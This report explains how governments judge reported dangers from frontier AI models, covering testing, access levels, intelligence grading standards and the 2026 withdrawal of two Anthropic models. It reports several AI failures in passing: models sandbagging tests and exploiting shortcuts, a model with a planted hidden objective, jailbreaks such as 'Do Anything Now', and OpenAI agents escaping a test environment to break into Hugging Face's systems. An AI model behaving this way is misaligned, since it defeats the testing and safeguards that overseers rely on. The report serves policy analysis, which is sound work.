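# How governments assess threats from advanced AI systems and obtain expertise from the companies that build them

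## What officials need to find out, and who can tell them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies train them, most of them in the United States and China. The same model may write business letters, software and, without safeguards, tools for breaking into other people's computers. Governments worry particularly about such hacking tools and about help with biological and chemical weapons. When an official hears that a model is dangerous, its developer, the company that trained it, has most of the facts needed to determine whether the claim is true.

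*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an information asymmetry between AI developers and outsiders. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but much of this stays unpublished. They also run models in-house that are more capable than any available to the public. Outsiders cannot reproduce the evidence themselves because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the developers' own researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular output, and they cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

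### Four questions inside one

To judge whether an AI system is dangerous, officials need to answer four separate questions: what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, what it adds to the tools people already have, and who can get hold of it.

Evaluations are systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects. A capability evaluation might ask the model to find and exploit flaws in software. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through tools, prompting or further training. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers gave it poor tools and little computing time. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told policymakers in July 2026 to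 read any estimate of cyber risk alongside the computing budget used to produce it. In experiments, researchers have also observed models underperforming when tested, which they call sandbagging. Scores can overstate a model's ability too, because models sometimes use shortcuts to reach the right answer on multiple-choice tests.

Safeguards are measures that make a deployed model refuse or block dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse, then add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, describes how widely jailbreaks differ in scope. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, like the "Do Anything Now" text that early ChatGPT users could attach to almost any question. A narrow one works for a single prompt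 or a few. Jailbreaks also vary in how long they last, from one exchange to long stretches of autonomous work. When the American developer Anthropic proposed its own severity scale, it pointed out that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe these differences to each other.

Officials need to assess a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. Lawfare explained that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable 5, the version offered to the public. A capability test of Mythos 5 therefore shows what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail.

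Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. One way to measure it is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, only an internet connection. The result depends on what the model is compared with, so a claim about marginal risk is worth little unless it states the comparison. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), compares a new model with currently available tools and information, including models that anyone can download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if poorly protected models are already in circulation, each one becomes a reason to accept the next, and the standard gets weaker. Both points seem right, because an official who ignores the baseline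 may restrict a model over something anyone could download, while one who uses the worst model in circulation as the baseline may never find grounds to act.

Who can use a model depends mostly on who has its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, it can tighten the filters, restrict the model to vetted customers or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight and anyone can run it. Publication is hard to undo. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and it may be impossible to verify that every copy is gone. Similarly, a jailbreak prompt that anyone can copy from a website is a bigger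 problem than a method that only one expert team can reproduce.

A true answer to one of these questions can still badly mislead an official about the overall threat. For example, learning that experts have jailbroken a new model doesn't tell an official how well protected it is. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested, but also a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The official still needs to know how hard the jailbreak was, what the model produced, and whether an older tool would have supplied the same thing. Governments already act on this kind of research. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that research into getting around Fable 5's safeguards led the US Commerce Department to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026.

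### Who can see what

The developer has the most information about a model, but less than people tend to assume. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes upstream information, about how the developer built and tested the model, from downstream information, about what happens in use. The developer has the upstream information, but much of the downstream information has to come from the organisations that deploy the model, and often nobody collects it.

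Government testers can try a model for themselves and set the results beside what their own security services know about attackers. They usually depend on the developer's consent to see a model before release. The bodies that matter most are these:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in 2026, is the US Commerce Department's testing centre. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
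- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence service and works with classified information about foreign hackers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
- The National Cyber Director advises the US president on cyber policy and coordinates it across agencies.
- AISI tests frontier models for the British government and, as CEPA reported, has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to see models before deployment.
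- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports of serious incidents from developers that signed the EU's code of practice.

The US government spreads this work across many agencies. A 2026 executive order shared responsibility for model testing among several security organisations, including the NSA and CISA, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. NIST recorded that a separate taskforce on testing AI for national security had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. An official may therefore find that several offices each have part of the answer to a question.

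Other companies deal with a model as customers, security researchers or rivals. They can attack the public product skillfully and know what the model did on their own systems, but they cannot see the developer's internal tests or anyone else's usage. Some of them also profit when a competitor does badly.

Independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, have the expertise and no product to sell, but the developer decides what they may look at.

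Intelligence agencies matter most where nobody will cooperate. They can look for chips, facilities and people. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Such signs can reveal that a programme exists, but they are much less useful for judging how well its model writes malicious code.

The press sometimes reveals what neither a company nor a government has announced, but its technical claims tend to be second- or third-hand. When TechSpot ran a story that Anthropic's Mythos had "reportedly" cracked classified NSA systems, its readers were at least two steps removed from whoever ran the test and had no way to learn what the model had been given to work with.

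### Levels of access

Two evaluators can both say that they tested a model and mean quite different things. In practice there are four levels of access.

| Access | What testers get | What it can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers use it | Whether safeguards resist outside attack | Abilities that refusals and usage limits mask |
| Safeguards removed | A version that does not refuse, with filters off | Something nearer the model's full ability | Behaviour that no test prompt happens to trigger |
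| Weights or internals | The model's inner workings, and the means to retrain it | Latent abilities that prompting misses | How the developer uses and monitors the model |
| Internal logs and staff | Records, monitoring systems, interviews | What the model actually did, and whether internal controls work | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* why each deeper level of access helps testers. With only the public product, testers may be unable to tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it, and usage limits may leave them with too few runs for a statistically sound result. Removing the safeguards solves much of this. But no set of prompts can cover everything a person might type, and methods that rely on prompts alone have proved unreliable at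 detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. Access to the model's internals lets testers read the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which gives steadier estimates than sampling its answers. It also lets them retrain the model on their own data to bring out dormant behaviour.

Developers resist giving testers this access because a model's output probabilities can help an outsider work out its size and design, and a tester's notes on how to defeat its filters would be valuable to an attacker. Companies can reduce the danger by letting testers work on the internals through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy of the weights.

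The time testers have matters as much as the depth of their access. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and another outside evaluator had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Terms for the depth of access also vary. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version of a model without refusals as "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to source code and logs. Officials will therefore learn more by asking exactly what the testers had access to than by relying on the label.

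Access to a company's logs and staff is the newest level. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two early cases. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that this inquiry had three researchers, six days and seven questions agreed in advance. Working inside the company got the investigators much closer to the facts than any outsider, but they could not run the most obvious test, which was to query the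 main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

### Why access to the model is not enough

Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which two teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Only the team with the weights and the training data found it; the other team had only an interface. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much access to the weights alone would have helped.

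Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, draw the distinctions more finely. They studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and identified seven things that the company typically has and its challenger lacks:

1. the model itself;
2. the data used to train and test it;
3. documentation of design decisions;
4. logs of how it behaved after release;
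5. expertise;
6. computing power;
7. infrastructure, meaning the tools and systems for running tests.

A government that obtains a model's weights still needs people who know how to elicit the model's abilities, chips to run it on and software to run the tests. Tests can show what the model might do for an attacker, but the government needs the usage logs to find out whether any attacker has tried.

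The court cases show why the neglected items, infrastructure and documentation, matter. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines it provided. After more than 150 hours of work, the programs and results stored on one machine were lost, and each side blamed the other. The newspaper had access to the data but no infrastructure of its own. Documentation can also look complete when it isn't. An audit of the source code of FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence, found a design choice that was not apparent from the published method and that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

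Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. A developer that will not hand over its model might offer fuller documents, selected logs and enough computing power for systematic tests. Goyal and colleagues tested this idea by varying model access, number of queries and computing capacity across three simulated audits. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals for estimating bias in small classifiers. Model access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a false response as the model's own. In the third audit, which tried to detect lies by four large language models, the first level of access to the internals brought most of the benefit. None of these tasks resembles finding out whether a frontier model can attack a power grid, and two of the three used toy models, so the specific trade-offs will not carry over.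 They will probably still vary with the question, so officials should decide what they need to prove before negotiating access.

### When the developer cannot be the witness

For most governments, the developer is usually foreign. Almost nine in ten notable models of 2024 came from the United States or China, by the count that Bengio and colleagues cite. If a foreign model is open-weight, testers can examine it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. If the model is closed, testers can use the public interface at best, and if it is only in internal use, they have no access.

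A developer that is willing to help may still answer too slowly, because lawyers must agree on terms and the company may not yet know the answer itself. In the OpenAI inquiry, the investigators had so much material that they handed substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The company may also be in dispute with the government that is asking, as Anthropic was in June 2026 over how serious the reported jailbreak was. A firm that expects a penalty or a lawsuit has good reason to guard its records. Cen and colleagues describe the problem this creates for litigants, who cannot justify a request for evidence without already having some of it. Governments have powers that private plaintiffs lack, but an official who must show grounds before using them can face the same problem.

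Developers that would otherwise talk to officials may withhold information to protect trade secrets or users' privacy. Pozniak and Sania (2026) add in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments impose secrecy too, because states hide how they use AI in diplomacy and intelligence, and their suppliers have contractual reasons to say little about failures in that work. One part of a government may therefore be unable to learn what a company knows from working for another part.

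Finally, a developer may answer questions promptly and readily but still have too much at stake to be the only source of evidence. American courts have faced this problem with TrueAllele, another DNA analysis program. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* in 2015, a California court refused a defendant access to the source code, partly because published validation studies already existed. In *State v. Pickett* in 2021, a New Jersey court noted that the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it, was an author of six of the seven studies. The court reasoned that it was circular to use a developer's own studies to block an independent check that might contradict them, and ordered access. Most courts have ruled the other way, declining to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties fought over TrueAllele's code.

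## Checking a warning that does not come from the developer

When officials cannot rely on the developer alone, they have to consider secondhand reports, which are claims about a model from anyone other than its developer or the officials' own testers. The source might be a customer, a rival, an academic, a foreign intelligence service or a newspaper, and is often repeating what somebody else saw. A secondhand report from Amazon led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such reports may well be right, but they usually reach officials as bare conclusions, which nobody can judge without the test or observation behind them.

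### From the conclusion back to the evidence

In a hypothetical case, an executive at a cloud company calls a ministry to say that a new model can break into hospital networks. The executive heard this from the company's head of security, who had read it on a slide by the outside contractor who ran the test.

The official should start by finding the contractor. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the same rule for US intelligence analysts, who should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. An official who stops at the executive cannot question anyone who saw the test, and may later count three people as three witnesses when only one of them saw anything.

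The contractor should then hand over the prompts, the model's full outputs, the tools it had, and the logs of both failed and successful runs. Without these, government testers have nothing to rerun and can only argue about whom to believe. Some warnings arrive only as a phone call, so the official should write down who said what and when. ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of such fleeting sources for at least a year.

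The official can use the logs to separate what the contractor observed from what people inferred. For example, the logs might show that the model exploited a known flaw in a copy of hospital booking software in 2 of 60 attempts, in a laboratory with the firewall switched off. The claim that the model can break into hospital networks is an inference from that observation. It assumes that real hospitals run the same unpatched version and that an attacker could reach it. A few calls to hospitals would test both assumptions. If nobody separates the observation from the inference, people start to treat the inference as fact and don't notice when one of its assumptions proves false.

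To judge marginal risk, meaning how much danger the new model adds to what existing models already pose, officials need the contractor to run the same task on older models and at least one open-weight model. This should take little extra work, because the test is already set up. If last year's open-weight model also succeeds twice in 60 attempts, withdrawing the new one will protect few hospitals. The person reporting a danger often won't have made this comparison, since customers test the product they use.

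Officials also need to know what the source of a warning stands to gain. A contractor may sell firewalls, and a cloud company may offer a competing model or own shares in the developer. Such interests affect how likely a false alarm is, but they don't make a warning false. Officials who don't ask about them may mistake a competitor's complaint for a neutral finding, but if they dismiss every source with an interest, they may reject a true warning about a problem nobody else has examined.

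Officials should put the claim to the developer last, because a company that knows about an accusation can prepare its answer. By then, they should already hold the evidence. They should give the company enough detail to reproduce the result and ask it to preserve its logs. The company might reply that it has already fixed the problem, or that the contractor had special permission to use the model with looser filters. It might also reply that dozens of other accounts have tried the same thing, which would make the problem more serious than the contractor knew. Officials who skip this step lose the usage records and may restrict a model over a fault that no longer exists. In an emergency, one official can call the contractor while another calls the developer.

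### What goes missing on the way

People shorten a claim each time they pass it on, and they tend to drop the qualifications first. In the hospital case, the ministry heard about neither the missing firewall nor the 58 failures. The table lists the details that people most often leave out.

| What drops out | What the listener may assume | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | The model attacked a real, defended target | What was the target, what tools did the model have, and which safeguards were on? |
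| Number of attempts | It works every time | How many runs and how many successes, at what computing cost? |
| Severity | The worst thing the words could mean | What did the model produce, and what would an attacker still have to do? |
| Comparison models | No other model can do this | Which other models tried the same task, and how did they do? |
| Whether the developer knows | Nobody is working on it | Who told the company, when, and what did it reply? |

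Learning the details that a warning left out doesn't always make the danger look smaller. A success rate of two in 60 can still be dangerous if an attacker can cheaply run the model thousands of times, because the attacker needs only one success. The same rate would matter less for advice on building a physical weapon, where every failure uses up materials and time. A contractor with poor tools may also have seen much less than the model can do.

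### Grading the source and the information separately

Military intelligence services use the Admiralty system, also used by NATO, to record how far they trust a report. Each report gets a letter for the source and a number for the information. *Admiralty Scale* lists the letters from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers as 1 (confirmed by other sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful) and 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that nobody can judge the source or the information yet, which is different from a low rating. As pangearesearch explains in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a report rated B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits what else the analyst knows, but has no independent confirmation.

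The two grades are separate because even a good source can pass on bad information, and a bad source is sometimes right. A respected security team that repeats a rumour might get a B for its record and a 6 for the rumour. An anonymous researcher with no record gets an F, but if the researcher attaches a prompt and government testers reproduce the result, the information may deserve a 1, the top grade. The US Army's definition of a 1, reproduced in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, requires confirmation by independent sources.

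Many people who report a danger in a new model will start at F (reliability cannot be judged), because officials have never had a warning from them before. An excellent record in cloud security doesn't show that a company is reliable on model capabilities if it has never run a capability evaluation. The grade is useful only if it describes the person who saw the danger firsthand, rather than an executive who did not, even if the ministry has known the executive for years.

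US intelligence agencies also have written standards for how analysts handle a report afterwards. According to the National Intelligence University, the September 11 attacks and the failed estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress in 2004 to require checks on how agencies express uncertainty. The current rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), require analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on one assumption, analysts should say so and explain what follows if it is wrong. They must also consider other explanations for the same facts, and should name future observations that would change their minds.

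Directive 203 also fixes what words of probability mean:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because a reader who sees "high confidence" beside "unlikely" can easily confuse the strength of the evidence with the likelihood of the event. Confidence is the weaker of the two measures. The National Intelligence University found that the directive had left the levels undefined and that agencies applied them inconsistently, so an official who receives a "moderate confidence" assessment should ask what its writer meant.

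Under Directive 206, the sourcing rule that directs analysts to the most original source, the description of a source can also include its access, motivation, possible bias and expertise. ODNI also strongly encourages analysts to summarize the sources as a group and note which ones meaningfully corroborate one another.

A note on the hospital case written to these standards would be short. It would say that a contractor who sells security products saw two successes in 60 laboratory runs, and that the danger to hospitals depends on an unchecked assumption about which software they run. It would also say that a successful attack by this route is unlikely, but that a success against a patched copy would change that judgment.

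### Six reports and one witness

Secondhand reports mislead people most when they are used as corroboration, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. They then receive a report of a kind that is four times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. For example, the reporter might raise the alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

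Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and the reporter would warn about 80 of them. The other 900 would be harmless, but the reporter would warn about 180 of them too. So 80 of the 260 warnings, or about 31%, would be true. The warning has roughly tripled the officials' estimate that the model is dangerous, from 10%, but the model is still more likely harmless than dangerous.

Further reports are easier to handle as odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

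odds after n independent reports = (1/9) × 4ⁿ

With one report, the odds are 4 to 9, which is the same 31%. With two reports the probability is 64%, and with three it is 88%. With six, the odds are 4,096 to 9, or 99.8%.

Now suppose that five of the six reporters are repeating the first. An engineer tells a government agency and a customer, the customer tells a newspaper, and a foreign intelligence service reads the newspaper and sends the agency a warning. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. If the later reporters would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, their reports don't change the odds, and the probability stays at 31%. In the language of Directive 203, the danger is "unlikely" if one person looked and "almost certain" if six did, but the official may receive six reports either way.

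Real cases usually fall between these extremes. A newspaper that has an expert rerun the test adds evidence of its own. Two laboratories that never speak to each other add less evidence than they seem to if both use the same faulty test script. A new report adds nothing if it would still have arrived had the first one been mistaken.

The same arithmetic shows how much a reporter's interests matter. A rival company might warn about 80% of dangerous models but also 60% of harmless ones, because it gains either way. Its report would raise the estimate only from 10% to 13%. Similarly, a developer's denial can lower the estimate, but not if the developer would deny every warning. These figures are illustrative, and officials will rarely know the real ones. But whether the witnesses are independent usually matters far more than whether the starting estimate is 10% or 15%.

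### The fuel pool at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to assess the danger with no control over the plant and little reliable information from the site. The plant's spent fuel, which stays hot for years, was normally kept in pools under about seven metres of water. If the water drains away, the fuel can overheat and release radioactive material. The pool at Unit 4 caused particular concern because the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had moved all the fuel from that unit's reactor into it for maintenance.

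The power failure had knocked out the pool's instruments, and radiation kept workers away. According to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016), nobody had data on water levels or temperatures in the damaged units' pools for almost two weeks. This appears to conflict with *US nuke chief*, in which CBS News reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency had listed a temperature of 183°F at Unit 4 on 14 and 15 March, then "no data" on the 16th.

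Early on 15 March an explosion wrecked the Unit 4 building. It looked like a hydrogen explosion. The reactor was empty and could not have produced the hydrogen, but hot fuel in a drained pool could have. The American and Japanese regulators both concluded that the fuel was exposed. TEPCO disagreed, arguing that the fuel had not yet produced enough heat to boil off so much water and that radiation nearby was too low for exposed fuel.

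On 16 March the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress, "There is no water in the spent fuel pool." Crikey quoted him as also saying that uncovered fuel had caused the explosion. RFE/RL noted that he did not tell the hearing where he got this information. He later said the information came from NRC staff and experts in Tokyo who were working with the utility, and that he hoped it was wrong.

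The warning was wrong. TEPCO observers in a helicopter had seen water above the fuel racks on the afternoon of 16 March, Japanese time, before the hearing opened in Washington. Yet three days later the NRC's team in Japan was still "fairly certain" that the pools at Units 3 and 4 were dry, according to the timeline that Lochbaum (2012) attached to *Lessons from Fukushima*. The NRC reversed itself in June after obtaining new video. Investigators concluded that autumn that the hydrogen had probably come from Unit 3 through a shared vent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Status of Spent Fuel in the Unit 1 Through 6*.

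The regulators had observed an explosion in a building with an empty reactor. They inferred that the water was missing because they assumed the hydrogen came from the same building. If analysts had written that assumption down, they might have considered other sources of hydrogen, such as the damaged reactors next door.

The apparent corroboration was weak too. Two national regulators agreed, but neither had a reading from the pool. A Japanese official argued that high radiation pointed to exposed fuel, while TEPCO thought the radiation was too low for that. The American Nuclear Society could not tell whether mid-March reports of a leak in the pool came from measured temperatures or from the belief that the pool's fuel had caused the explosion. If they came from that belief, they confirmed nothing. TEPCO was right, even though it had the most to lose from bad news. Its interest was a good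 reason to check its denial, but not to discount the measurements it offered.

The danger was still real. The National Academies could not rule out that some fuel was briefly uncovered before 21 April. They also found that an unplanned leak into the pool from a flooded chamber beside it had been essential in keeping the fuel covered. Without that leak, the water level could have fallen well below the top of the fuel in early April.

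The US embassy advised Americans to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, while Japan had ordered evacuation only within about 12 miles. Scientific American's *Fukushima Crisis Worsens as U.S. Warns of a Large Radiation Release* attributed this advice to the claim about the pool. Transcripts of NRC calls, described in The Japan Times' *Transcripts sketch out NRC's 3/11 confusion* (2012), show that officials relied partly on the belief that the pool had drained and its walls had "crumbled". But the NRC (2011) told Senator Jim Webb in a letter that two computer calculations had also informed the decision.

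NRC staff ran one of the two calculations early on 15 March, the day before Jaczko's testimony. It covered only one reactor, Unit 2, and no fuel pool. Staff assumed that the reactor's containment had failed completely and that radioactive material escaped unfiltered for ten hours. The estimated dose 50 miles away was 8.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose), compared with an official guideline of 1 rem for protecting the public. The other calculation, a day later, combined damage at two reactors with the total loss of the Unit 4 pool.

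The letter came from an agency defending itself, but the dated calculation is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, and it shows that the NRC had grounds for the 50-mile advice that didn't depend on the pool. Those grounds were also hypothetical, since the agency called its figures "conservative, rough estimates". They don't explain why the NRC chose 50 miles, because the single-reactor calculation stopped at that distance, where the dose was still eight times the guideline. A different reason appears in the transcripts. In a call quoted in Bloomberg's *Wider U.S. Evacuation at Fukushima Supported in NRC Transcripts* (2012), the NRC's executive director for operations told Jaczko that the agency would go out to 50 miles for a similar accident in the United States.

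So the false belief contributed to the advice, but it is hard to say that the advice would have been different without it.

### When waiting costs more than being wrong

The NRC's defenders could also say that it was right to act before it knew. An evacuation is expensive and frightening, but people can go home again. Staying through a large release could do permanent harm. Officials who hear that an AI model is dangerous face the same choice, and they can set it out with two costs. Let F be the cost of restricting a harmless model, D the harm from leaving a dangerous one alone, and p the probability that the danger is real. If those are the only two options, restricting is better when:

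p × D > (1 − p) × F

At 31%, D has to be more than 2.25 times F, and at 10%, more than nine times F. So a single weak report can justify action when the possible harm is large enough. Officials who mistake circular reporting for six independent witnesses, and so put the probability at 99.8%, would restrict the model to prevent a harm 400 times smaller than the cost of restricting it.

Usually, though, they can also check first. Suppose that checking takes two days and settles the question, that F is 1 and that D is 10. The expected costs at 31% then depend on how much of the harm a dangerous model would do in those two days:

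| Choice | Harm in two days is 1 | Harm in two days is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Check for two days, then decide | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Do nothing | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Checking the warning first is best if the harm would build slowly, but if it would come fast, officials should restrict the model before they know whether the warning is correct. Doing nothing is the worst choice in either case, even though the model is probably harmless.

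A temporary measure can be better still. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it might switch off one feature or admit only vetted customers for two days. If the loss from doing so is a tenth of the loss from a full restriction, the expected loss from acting on a false alarm falls to about 0.07. The measure would then be worth taking even against fairly slow harms, provided it blocks the danger.

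This reasoning is weak because anybody can justify a restriction by naming a large enough D. If the supposed harm is a thousand times the cost of the restriction, a probability of 0.1% is enough, and almost any rumour would meet that threshold. Estimates of harm therefore need the same scrutiny as the report itself. False alarms also do harm beyond a single decision. People may ignore the next warning, and companies that see officials act on unchecked claims have a reason to send in more of them about their competitors.

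Temporary measures also tend to outlast the reasons for them unless somebody sets a date for reviewing them. Officials could copy the rule that intelligence agencies use in a crisis. Analysts may issue an assessment before its sourcing is complete, but ODNI requires them to reissue it with full sourcing as soon as they can, and within 30 days. By comparison, the NRC took three months to correct what its chairman had told Congress about the pool.

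## How a report from Amazon led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had withdrawn both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version reserved for vetted organisations, because of an order from the US Commerce Department. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials acted about a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told them that his researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Many of these officials already distrusted Anthropic, mostly for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

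### Why officials distrusted Anthropic

The most public quarrel was over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. It also named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which stopped defence contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon. The administration had never before applied this label to a US business, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

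David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had earlier accused Anthropic of stoking fear about AI to win regulation that suited it. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Sacks denying that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the June order.

Relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic released the first Mythos model. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic coordinated with US security agencies and gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The programme started with 12 partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, and later added about 40 more American software companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, largely because such attacks could harm the financial system.

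Intelligence agencies also tried the model on their own systems. Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly secure government computers within hours, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. The official who disclosed this said it didn't mean the model had exploited them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, the day of Jassy's warning, when he said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and attributed this to the head of the NSA.

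The third dispute was over who could use Mythos. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post's account in SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, officials began to consider export controls when Anthropic did not name the additions for several days. The NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

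*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm without any such threat. Some reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

The Post relied on anonymous officials, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman, as Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out. But the White House separately told Axios that the threat came first. Officials were therefore probably considering an export order before anyone at Amazon had tested Fable 5, and Amazon's report gave them a reason to issue it.

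### From the release to Jassy's warning

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days later, Axios reported that Anthropic said it had received explicit approval. The difference matters because officials who only raised no objection had not vouched for the safeguards.

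On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. He called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the national security threat they pose, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted a set legal process, but he was also telling Washington that a model like the one he had just released was dangerous without its safeguards.

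Amazon's researchers were already testing those safeguards. They found a way to get information from Fable 5 that they believed could help a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Jassy was on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the finding, and that the officials urged him to take it to Bessent. He spoke to Bessent the same day. Axios reported that Amazon called administration officials that night to share its report.

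Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered the report. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks". The two versions may describe the same events, since White House officials who told Jassy to go to Bessent had, in a sense, asked for the report. But that wouldn't explain why Amazon was testing Fable 5, and Nolan found it unclear whether the White House had requested the tests.

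Amazon was less likely than a rival to raise a false alarm deliberately, because a shutdown would hurt its investment in Anthropic. It had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also supplied Anthropic with chips. Jassy may not have expected a shutdown, because he also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. By Friday evening, however, the government had acted only against Anthropic.

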